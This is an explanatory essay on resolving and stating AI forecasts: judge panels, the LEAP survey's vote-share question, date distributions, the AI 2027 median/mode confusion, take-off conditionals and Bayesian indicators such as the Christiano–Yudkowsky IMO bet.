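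## Letting judges or panels decide what exact criteria cannot

The arbiter in the growth bet will be needed only if the official figures fail. Many claims about AI cannot be checked against official figures, so somebody has to decide them entirely by judgement.

Even a precise test can exclude an event close to the one its author had in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts and skilled forecasters when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. A judge asked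 only whether a government had kept people from using a powerful model might well have counted it.

### Forecasting a verdict

Open Philanthropy describes a "human judge" method that can make almost any vague forecast scorable. The author writes down the claim without removing its vague words, and adds the reasons behind it and some examples of what would and would not satisfy it. The author then names a person or panel to rule on the claim at a set date, and the forecaster predicts the ruling. The ruling can be a yes or no, or a rating of the claim's accuracy on a scale.

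The November timeline failed the clairvoyance test because of the word "able". A judged version might read:

- Claim: by 31 December 2027, AI is able to automate all white-collar work.
- Reason for asking: employers could then replace their office staff quickly, whether or not they have begun to.
- Would count: an AI that could take over from almost any accountant, lawyer or office manager for months, with no more supervision than a new employee gets, even if few employers have switched.
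- Would not count: an AI that does most of the tasks but needs a person to check every piece of work.
- Judges: five named people, at least two of whom run offices outside the AI industry. The majority decides.
- Fallback: three named deputies, in a fixed order. If fewer than three people can serve, the forecast is void.

This version passes the test, because a clairvoyant could see how the judges will vote. But the forecaster now has to predict how the judges will think as well as how AI will progress.

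A Metaculus question asked whether "low-energy nuclear reaction" technologies, better known as cold fusion, would prove effective before 2019. For a yes, one of two groups of developers had to produce "fairly convincing evidence" that its device gave off much more heat than its electrical and chemical inputs could explain. "Fairly convincing" meant that the judges thought the claim more than 50% likely to be true. Huw Price and Carl Shulman were to decide by New Year's Eve 2018. If they disagreed, a majority of three physicists, Anthony Aguirre, Martin Rees and Max Tegmark, would decide. The rule used the word "bet", which suggests that Price and Shulman had taken opposite sides and so needed a tiebreak.

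Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 2% chance that the technology worked. If it worked, the developers had a 50% chance of convincing the judges in time. If it didn't, there was still a 1% chance that faulty measurements would convince them. The probability of a yes is then

$$0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 0.02$$

Half of that comes from the chance that the judges would be fooled. A forecaster asked about something very unlikely should therefore think as much about the judges' mistakes as about the event.

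### From written rules to one man's opinion

Some forecasters leave the decision to judges but set detailed rules for how the judges make it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. Under their written rules, three judges each hold a two-hour typed conversation with each of four candidates, one computer and three human "foils".

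The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils. The second condition stops a machine from winning if the judges find it barely believable and clearly the least human of the four candidates.

Kapor and Kurzweil didn't have to define intelligence, which they might have argued about for years. They did define a human, as a biological person whose intelligence no machine or genetic engineering has enhanced beyond the levels of 2001. Without that definition, a person with a brain implant could have competed against the machine and raised the standard it had to meet. The test is overseen by a committee with one member from each side and a third chosen jointly, or by the Long Now Foundation, which hosts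 the bet, if the two sides can't agree. The growth bet has no such clause. The Kapor-Kurzweil bet still depends on somebody organising the trial. If nobody does, no machine will have passed, and Kapor wins by default.

At the other extreme, a question can rest on one person's opinion. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, included a question that resolves on whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. This takes little effort and avoids the four competing definitions of AGI, and Bostrom has thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone. But like a question about when a losing candidate will concede, it depends on how one person words a statement. If Bostrom comes to prefer another term, or says only that AGI has "more or less" arrived, forecasters will argue over what he meant. He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in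 2100, so a forecast for that year would also need someone to replace him if he dies first.

Some forecasts rely on a hypothetical panel. METR (2025) reports a survey about whether the growth of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave it 8%. Earlier research had measured better algorithms by how well a model predicts text, which misses improvements from later stages of training. The survey therefore refers to a "theoretical" panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to compare the economic value of models. This helps forecasters think about the same quantity, but someone must appoint a real panel before anyone can score the forecasts.

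### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Panel resolution means deciding an outcome by what a named group of people later say about it. The largest attempt to do this for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy answer five or six questions in each roughly monthly survey, as do superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Experts earn about $167 a survey and can win prizes for accuracy. If all 339 took part, their fees would total about $57,000 a survey, or some $10,000 a question, which supports Open Philanthropy's warning that human judging is often prohibitively expensive.

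The researchers use published data where they can and otherwise rely, to varying degrees, on human judgement. If Epoch AI, the developer of the FrontierMath benchmark, stops publishing credible scores, at least three experts from outside the panel will help settle the question about that benchmark. Another question was whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. "Substantially" is vague, so five mathematicians from the relevant field will vote on whether the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Where a number exists in principle but nobody has published it, the LEAP panellists will estimate it on the resolution date. For some of the broadest questions, the panellists' opinion is the outcome. The researchers regard one question, which compares AI's impact by 2040 with that of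 past inventions, as inherently subjective and will not resolve it.

The AGI question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) belongs to the broadest group. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this if it happened. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The benchmark is people's performance in 2025, and the system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

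The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a majority before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. The experts' 2050 date assumes that a majority will agree at some point, so it is not the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance is 62.5%. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same expert. The forecast also concerns the year of agreement, which could come well after a system meets the definition.

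The announcement defines AGI in two different ways, which could cause trouble later. A footnote defines it as a system that beats the "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI that was better than nine accountants in ten but worse than the best would meet the main text's definition but not the footnote's. As with the growth bet, a record should keep the original wording.

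### Three scenarios for 2030

In the panel's first survey, the researchers described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes decent short stories, but scientific breakthroughs still come from people. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person up to five days. It drafts publishable novels, and robots can unload a dishwasher in any American home. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people. It does years of research in months or less and writes a prize-worthy novel, and its robots can fix the plumbing and do the dishes at the same time.

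An ability counts if an AI can perform it reliably and for no more than a professional cost in 2025, even if regulation or habit prevents its use. In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel which scenario best matches progress to date. If LEAP no longer exists, the institute will recruit a similar panel.

The researchers asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. The answers were predicted vote shares, which are not probabilities. A candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. But the first version of the report treated the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

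A forecaster might be 51% sure that progress will be so fast that every panellist votes "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. The survey allows only one number for the share, and LEAP scores it by the squared gap between the predicted share and the actual one. The forecaster's best answer is therefore the average of the possible shares, weighted by probability, which is 51%. Another forecaster who is certain that the panel will split 51 to 49 in favour of "rapid" would also answer 51%. The first thinks a majority for "rapid" is barely more likely than not and expects a penalty of about 0.25, while the second is sure of a majority and expects no penalty. An observer can't tell them apart before the vote.

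In titotal's critique of the survey, the blogger gives examples in which the two numbers come apart. To simplify, suppose that progress is either rapid or not. Let $p$ be the probability that it is, $r$ the share of panellists who will vote "rapid" if it is, and $s$ the share who will do so if it isn't. The expected share of votes is

$$pr + (1-p)s$$

In one of titotal's examples, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and imagines a panel of 57. The forecaster expects 49 votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it is not. That averages to about 21 votes, or 37% of the panel, when weighted by the forecaster's probabilities (titotal gives 20 votes and 35%), so the forecaster should answer 37% despite believing the chance is 23%.

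The same formula can also convert an average answer back into a probability. The table shows that probability for an average answer of 23% under different beliefs about the panel.

| Expected "rapid" votes if progress is rapid | Expected "rapid" votes if it is not | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

So a small change in how reliable the experts think their colleagues are can turn a serious possibility into a remote one. The published 23% equals the probability only if the experts expect the panel to be unanimous and correct, or the errors cancel out.

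The experts also may not have answered the question they were asked. The text ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder of the question at the end. Titotal reports that one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it, and suspects that many others did too, though nobody knows how many. If everyone had made the same mistake and simply given a probability, the original sentence in the report would have been accurate by accident.

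The researchers defended the design by saying that they want to measure the experts' accuracy, and that anyone can count votes even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. They also trust the panel more than any one member. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, gave the example of a stubborn expert, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still usefully forecast what his colleagues will say. Karger added that the criticism had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support.

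Titotal accepted that the problem concerned one question out of 18, but noted that only a handful dealt with AI progress in general. The reply about Bob was that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who expects an even split might think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or that panellists vote at random.

The critics were right about what the number meant. After an exchange with titotal and Yarrow Bouchard, who had spotted the mistake first, the researchers corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The researchers were also right that a forecast of votes can be scored, so a careful author would ask for both the probability of a scenario and a forecast of the vote. Titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario, then the probability that each will get the most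 votes, and perhaps the share of the panel that will choose a scenario if it happens. The first answer shows what the expert believes about AI, and the others can be scored against the vote.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a probability from a later survey, in which economists gave an average 14% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match in 2030. This doesn't show a fall from the earlier 23%, which was a share of votes from a wider group of experts.

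The institute has since used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts, which makes the counting rule more important. In the survey on major risks, the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion if AI progress by 2030 was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. Suppose the vote in December 2030 is 40% slow, 25% moderate and 35% rapid. Anyone scoring the forecasts must know whether a scenario needs a majority or only the most votes. If it needs a majority, both forecasts are void, but if it needs only the most votes, the $46 billion forecast counts.

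### Guarding against unreliable judges

Judges die, retire and lose interest, so it helps to name spares at the start, when they are easier to agree on. If each judge independently has an 80% chance of being able and willing to serve in fifteen years, a panel that needs all three of its members has only a 51% chance of having enough judges to reach a verdict. A panel of five that needs any three has a 94% chance.

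Institutions that act as judges need substitutes too, because a question may outlast them. Murphy and colleagues promised monthly surveys for at least three years, which takes LEAP to mid-2028, but the scenario vote is due in December 2030 and the AGI question could stay open until the end of 2099. The rules for the scenario question provide for a replacement panel of 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy specialists. According to the same report, however, the experts who took part in the first three surveys were 22% computer scientists and 24% economists. A replacement panel that followed the rules would therefore look quite different from the one whose votes the forecasters were predicting. This may not matter much, since the researchers found few differences between the groups' forecasts, but the rule should base the replacement on the panel's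 makeup when the forecasts were submitted.

Standards can shift even if the judges stay the same. People have often stopped regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once machines acquired it. Comparing AI with workers in 2025, as LEAP does, or with unenhanced humans of 2001, as Kapor and Kurzweil did, removes part of the problem. The author can also write ten imaginary cases and have the judges rule on them at the start and again just before the real verdict. Different answers the second time would show that the judges' standards have changed.

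A panel's standards can also change when its membership changes. The number of completed LEAP surveys fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by 4% between the second and third. If sceptics drop out faster than enthusiasts, the remaining panel will lean towards "rapid" without anybody changing their mind. Publishing the votes of long-standing members separately would reveal this.

A forecast might influence the verdict on it. LEAP's experts predict the result of a vote in which they will later take part, and they can win money if they are right. With 339 voters, one person can move the result by only 0.3 percentage points, so there is little to gain from voting dishonestly. On a panel of three, one vote can decide the result, so small panels should exclude anyone who has made a forecast or a bet on the outcome. Judges should also vote privately and give written reasons. A published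 probability such as 23% may sway even an honest judge who treats it as the respectable view, so it helps to keep the probabilities from judges until they have ruled. LEAP also plans to reward honest votes by comparing them with other panellists' answers.

The hardest problem is that judges may already disagree about the present. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025. Bouchard, who had read the same page of text, thought it so ambitious that its chance of arriving by 2030 was well below one in a thousand, partly because it includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard pointed out that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, although that question had stricter conditions. If the judges also disagree in December 2030, the vote may reflect how they read the scenarios more than the state of AI.

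The trouble arises partly because each scenario combines many abilities. AI might reach the rapid level in programming while household robots stay at the slow one. The survey's panellists must choose the best match "in sum", so each decides privately how to weigh household chores against novel writing. Separate votes on software, research, writing and robots would show where panellists disagree. An author can also ask the judges, on the day of writing, whether the claim is already true. If a third of them say yes, the wording needs more work before anyone assigns the claim a probability.

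## Stating probabilities over dates

Once the wording of a claim with a deadline is precise enough, each forecaster needs to give only one probability, such as 0.65 for "before 2028". But people who ask about timelines usually want to know when something will happen, and forecasters tend to answer with a year.

A predicted year on its own is hard to score. Suppose someone predicts that the AI Futures Project's automated coder milestone will be reached in 2030, and it is reached in 2032. That is a good result for a forecaster who thought any date up to 2050 quite possible and a bad one for someone who was sure of 2030, but both would have written "2030". If 2033 begins without an automated coder, nobody can yet say how large the error is, because it is still growing.

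### Reading a distribution

The remedy is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each of several dates. The table shows forecasts from two invented forecasters, A and B, both writing at the end of 2026. The last two columns give the chance that the automated coder arrives between one date and the next.

| By the end of | A | B | A, since the previous date | B, since the previous date |
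|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 2028 | 30% | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| 2030 | 50% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| 2035 | 75% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 2050 | 90% | 75% | 15% | 35% |
| After 2050, or never | | | 10% | 25% |

If $F(t)$ is the probability of arrival by date $t$, the chance of arrival after date $a$ and no later than date $b$ is

$$F(b) - F(a)$$

A thinks the automated coder is as likely as not to have arrived by the end of 2030, so that date is A's median, or 50th percentile. A's 10th percentile is the end of 2027 and A's 90th is the end of 2050, and the span between them is A's 80% interval.

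The mode is the single most likely year. Dividing each interval's probability by the number of years it covers gives a probability for each year. For A, 2027 gets 10%, 2028 gets 20%, the next two years get 10% each, the five after that get 5% each, and the years from 2036 to 2050 get 1% each. A's mode is 2028, although A gives a 70% chance that the automated coder comes later than that or never. The mode falls before the median because the distribution is skewed, since the event could come decades later than expected but can't come much earlier.

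If A could announce only one year, the best choice would depend on the scoring rule. If only an exact hit counts, A should say 2028. If the penalty is the number of years the forecast is off by, A should give the median, the end of 2030. If the penalty is the square of that number, A should give the mean, which is about the end of 2036 if A spreads the last 10% evenly over the rest of the century. If A sees any chance that the automated coder never arrives, there is no finite mean.

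B's median has to be interpolated, because it lies between 2035 and 2050. B's probability rises by 35 points over those 15 years, and it has to rise by 10 points to get from 40% to 50%. If it rises evenly, it reaches 50% after 4.3 years, in the spring of 2040. If B instead thinks that each year carries the same chance of arrival, given that the event hasn't happened yet, the median falls in early 2039. The record should include the rule for filling gaps, or B could add a figure for 2040.

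Both forecasters give 25% to the years 2031–2035, although their medians are about a decade apart. An arrival in 2033 would therefore fall in a period that they thought equally likely. They differ much more about 2028, to which A gives 20% and B only 3%.

A median can also move without the forecaster changing their mind. Suppose the end of 2028 comes with no automated coder and A has learned nothing else. A had put 70% on later dates or never, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is now 20/70, or 29%. A's new median is the end of 2033, three years later than before, while B's moves by only about a year. Readers should check how much of a shift is due to the passage of time before treating a later median as a retraction.

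### A share for "never"

A's table leaves 10% unassigned and B's leaves 25%. Each remainder combines the probability that the automated coder will come after 2050 with the probability that it will never come. The forecaster should state the two separately. A might put 7% on later dates and 3% on never, in which case the cumulative distribution levels off at 97%. Without that split, an analyst who fits a smooth curve through A's numbers will probably draw it rising to 100%.

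Nobody can observe that something never happens, so "never" also needs a closing date, such as "not by the end of 2100". The probability of "never" depends on what the forecast assumes. A forecaster who assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development has excluded a permanent ban, and should therefore give "never" a lower probability than someone forecasting without that assumption.

The LEAP panel's AGI question has two parts, first whether AGI will arrive and then when, which makes the chance of "never" hard to overlook. But the second answer is a median conditional on AGI arriving, not an ordinary median. On the condition that the automated coder arrives by 2050, B's median is mid-2035, nearly five years earlier than B's ordinary median.

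### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Confusing a mode with a median has already caused a public misunderstanding. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Lifland and Dean, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would happen in 2027.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began but had moved later by the time of publication, Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). Moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, and everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, the authors call 2027 their modal year and say that their medians were "somewhat longer".

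How much longer depended on the person and the milestone. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder because the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The AGI medians come from the AI Futures Project's later *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, where AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

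| Forecaster in April 2025 | Median for superhuman coder | 80% interval | Median for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario | | | 2028 |
| Lifland, author of the scenario | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 | 2031 |
| Jurkovic, co-author of the supplement only | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 | |
| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch, combined | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 | |

In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that team members other than Kokotajlo had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He gave no separate figures for himself, Larsen or Dean. The figures in the table that come from the supplement are overall forecasts, which allow for influences outside the forecasters' models, such as geopolitics and the economy.

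Alexander suggested that readers think of the scenario as "80th percentile fast". He meant it was faster than about 80% of the futures they considered possible, which puts it near the 20th percentile of arrival dates. A reader who took "80th percentile" as a percentile of dates would wrongly conclude that AI would probably arrive before 2027. A record should therefore say "20% by the end of 2027", which is unambiguous.

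A more general reason that detailed scenarios tend to run early is that the writer picks the likelier outcome at each step. Suppose a project has four steps, and each takes six months with probability 60% and eighteen months with probability 40%. If the writer picks the likelier duration every time, the project in the story takes two years. But the chance that all four steps go that fast is only 13%, and the median for the whole project is four years. Lifland describes a similar problem with surprises. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the likelier outcome will never include it. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%.

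### How the newspapers compared the forecasts

In late December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, and in January several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its prediction. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and set 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also called 2027 the most likely year, then compared it with 2034 and reported a delay of about three years.

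According to the AI Futures Project, these stories compared an old mode with a new figure that came from running the model once with every input at its median. Such a run can give a significantly different date from the median of many runs with varying inputs. Neither date is the same as a person's overall forecast, which also allows for the model being wrong. In April 2025, for example, Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his overall median was 2030. The newspapers also attributed the model's default settings to Kokotajlo, when they were Lifland's.

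Comparing medians with medians shows the change more clearly. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the group assumes in its own graph, these are delays of about two and a half and three and a half years. So the newspapers were right that the authors had moved their forecasts later, and the Independent's figure of three years is close to the change in these medians. But a reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have inferred a delay of seven years.

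The authors were partly to blame. They conceded that the comparison was hard to get right because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They had also put the mode in the title. The supplement had contained the information for an accurate headline from the beginning, but that headline would have needed a median and a range instead of a single year.

The AI 2027 scenario should also be judged separately from the forecasters' medians. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, but the pair's medians in April 2025 already implied that events would probably move more slowly than in the scenario. The delay reported in January did not last. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April Kokotajlo's median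 for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that a still more capable AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

### Take-off speed given the first milestone

Take-off speed needs a distribution too, but it is measured from the arrival of the automated coder, which hasn't happened yet. The forecaster can state a conditional distribution, giving the probability that, if the automated coder arrives, superintelligence follows within one, two, five and ten years, and the probability that it never follows. If the automated coder never arrives, this part of the forecast is void.

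One set of these numbers is enough only if the forecaster expects the same take-off speed whenever the first milestone comes. The speed may depend on the date. If AI turns out to be very good at speeding up AI research, the automated coder should come early and superintelligence should follow quickly. But if the automated coder comes late, there will be more computers, so more copies of it could run, which might make the take-off faster.

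Suppose A finds the first argument more convincing and fills in the following table.

| When the automated coder arrives | Chance | Chance of superintelligence within two years, if so | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 40% | 30% | 12% |

Given arrival by 2050, A puts the chance of a two-year take-off at 42/90, or 47%. If A had published only that figure and the 50% for arrival by 2030, a reader would naturally have multiplied them and concluded that A saw a 23% chance of an automated coder by 2030 with superintelligence within two years. A's actual figure is 30%. Anyone deciding how much to prepare for an early and sudden take-off needs that figure and can't recover it from the two separate statements. A joint statement, like the last column, gives the chance of each combination of date and speed.

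Subtracting the median date for the automated coder from the median date for superintelligence doesn't necessarily give the median length of the take-off between them. For example, a forecaster might consider three futures equally likely: the automated coder arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2029, or in 2030 and 2040, or in 2036 and 2037. The median dates are 2030 and 2037, which are seven years apart. But the take-offs last one year, ten years and one year, so the median take-off is one year.

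A forecaster who uses a simulation can avoid this error by keeping the dates in pairs. The AI Futures Project predicts the automated coder and superintelligence with a single model, so each simulated future can supply both dates, and the gap between them can be recorded directly. Any adjustments by hand then have to apply to the pair. In January 2026, Lifland set his median for the automated coder about a year and a half later than his model's, but his median for AGI a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's take-off was too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Together, the two changes made the gap between his medians about three years shorter than the model's. Someone who saw only one of his dates would have thought him more cautious than his model if it was the date for the automated coder, or less cautious if it was the date for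 AGI.

### How the question moves the answer

These tables assume that forecasters have stable beliefs and only have to write them down, but surveys of AI researchers suggest that the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

A surveyor can ask forecasters for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening, or for the probability that it will happen by a given year. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for AI, although the two formats should agree because both describe how likely the event is by each date. Researchers asked when high-level machine intelligence would reach a 50% chance gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for its chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Nobody yet knows which format gives better forecasts, because the dates in question are still decades away.

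The noun in the question matters even more. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the 50% date for machines being able to do all tasks was 2047, but for all occupations it was 2116. The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

Both questions concern what machines could do, whether or not employers adopt them, so it is hard to see how machines could do every task by 2047 and still be unable to do some occupation for another 69 years. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of priests, judges and others whose work seems to require a human being. The respondents who forecast occupations had also just considered several particular jobs, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. The 69-year gap is about five times the 13-year shift in the tasks forecast since the previous year's survey. A newspaper that compared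 the 2023 tasks figure with an earlier occupations figure would find a dramatic change that came from the difference between the questions, not from AI.

The format of a question can affect estimates of small probabilities more than anything the respondent knows. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that humanity will go extinct by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of a few per cent. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events for comparison, gave a median below one in ten million, which is lower by a factor of several hundred thousand. Because only the second group saw those odds, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the format.

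One plausible explanation is that people answering in percentages treat 1% as the smallest number available, while "1 in X" lets them write a million as easily as a hundred. The smaller answer isn't necessarily better, because few people have any feeling for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion. The Brier score would hardly help to choose between the two answers. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of one in ten million scores practically zero.

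### Formats to record together

Since no format has proved the most accurate, a forecaster should answer in more than one and see whether the answers agree. For the automated coder, a good order is:

1. Name the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.
2. On another day, without looking at those years, give the probability of arrival by each of five or six fixed dates, and the share for "not by 2100".
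3. Write any probability below 5% as "1 in X" too. B's 2% by the end of 2027 becomes 1 in 50, and B may find on reflection that 1 in 200 is closer to the truth.
4. Compare the two sets of answers and settle on one cumulative distribution. This is the version that others will score, but the earlier answers stay in the record, because the gap between them shows how firm the belief was.
5. Give the take-off distribution separately for early and late arrivals of the automated coder.

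A survey can give the first two questions to random halves of its sample and publish both results before combining them. It can do the same with the questions about "tasks" and "occupations". An individual forecaster should answer both the tasks and occupations questions and, if the dates differ by decades, explain what a machine that can do every task still couldn't do.

Any single year in a title or summary should be labelled as a mode, a median or a model's output, with the person's name, the milestone and the condition beside it. For A, that might read: "Median for the automated coder, end of 2030; most likely year, 2028; 10% chance that it comes after 2050 or never."

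## Choosing near-term predictions that bear on the distant claim

Forecasters can score near-term predictions decades before they can score a probability distribution that runs to 2100, but the near-term predictions help only if their outcomes are evidence about the distant claim. An indicator is a prediction recorded to provide that evidence. Many predictions about AI in 2027 make poor indicators because people with very different long-term expectations would make similar predictions for that year.

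### How an early event shifts the odds

Suppose an observer is weighing a fast view, that the automated coder arrives by the end of 2030, against a slow view, that it arrives later or never. The observer gives the fast view a 25% probability, or odds of 1 to 3.

Now take some event that may or may not happen in 2027. If the fast view is right, the event has a 60% chance, and if the slow view is right, it has a 20% chance. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is 3. Writing $F$ and $S$ for the two views and $E$ for the event, Bayes' rule is

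$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

If the event happens, the odds become $\frac{1}{3} \times 3 = 1$, and the probability of the fast view rises to 50%. If it doesn't happen, the chances to compare are 40% and 80%, so the odds halve to 1 to 6 and the probability of the fast view falls to about 14%.

Before 2027, the observer should give the event a 30% chance (25% × 60% + 75% × 20%). A 30% chance of ending at 50% and a 70% chance of ending at 14.3% average out to 25%, the observer's starting estimate. The average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, should always equal the current estimate, because people who expect the evidence to move them in a particular direction on average should have moved already. This rule is a useful check on a forecaster's numbers.

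Likelihood ratios from independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. The base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio measures the evidence in bits, and one bit doubles the odds. This logarithm also equals the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores on the same question, if the scores use base 2.

### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their rival views of take-off led to different predictions. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the human time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated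 as exactly 16%.

A gold medal was therefore worth

$$\log_2 \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

to Yudkowsky, while four years without one would have been worth

$$\log_2 \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

to Christiano. The amounts differ because both men expected no gold medal, so its absence would hardly have distinguished them.

The bet was also a weak test when they made it. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he could expect a net $0.16 \times 1 - 0.84 \times 0.13$, or about 0.05 bits, of evidence in his favor. They would have needed about twenty such bets to expect one bit in total. Christiano said he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets and invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability. At 32%, a gold medal would have given two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and its absence 0.44 bits against it.

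Even one bit of evidence from the bet measures only who forecast the Olympiad better. Christiano first wrote that, if he and Yudkowsky started with equal weight, a gold medal should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought 1.05 times would be more reasonable, since neither had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. People wanted to know whose picture of AI was right, and the bet was weak evidence of that because it compared only a few hours of thought by each man.

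Christiano said in advance how far a gold medal would change his long-range forecasts. His probability of a hard (very fast) take-off might rise from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 2. He gave no figures for the other outcome, but they follow from his 8% probability of a gold medal. Without one, his probability of a hard take-off should have fallen to about 28%.

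He also said the bet would reveal little about extrapolating trends, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving. He thought other questions would bear on those points, but the two men couldn't find one they disagreed on.

### The 2025 result

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on the bet's Manifold page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, how he would judge it. The AI had to exist by 15 July, submit one proof for each problem, work within the time limits and solve enough problems, with no partial credit. A company could mark its own entry if the marks looked defensible.

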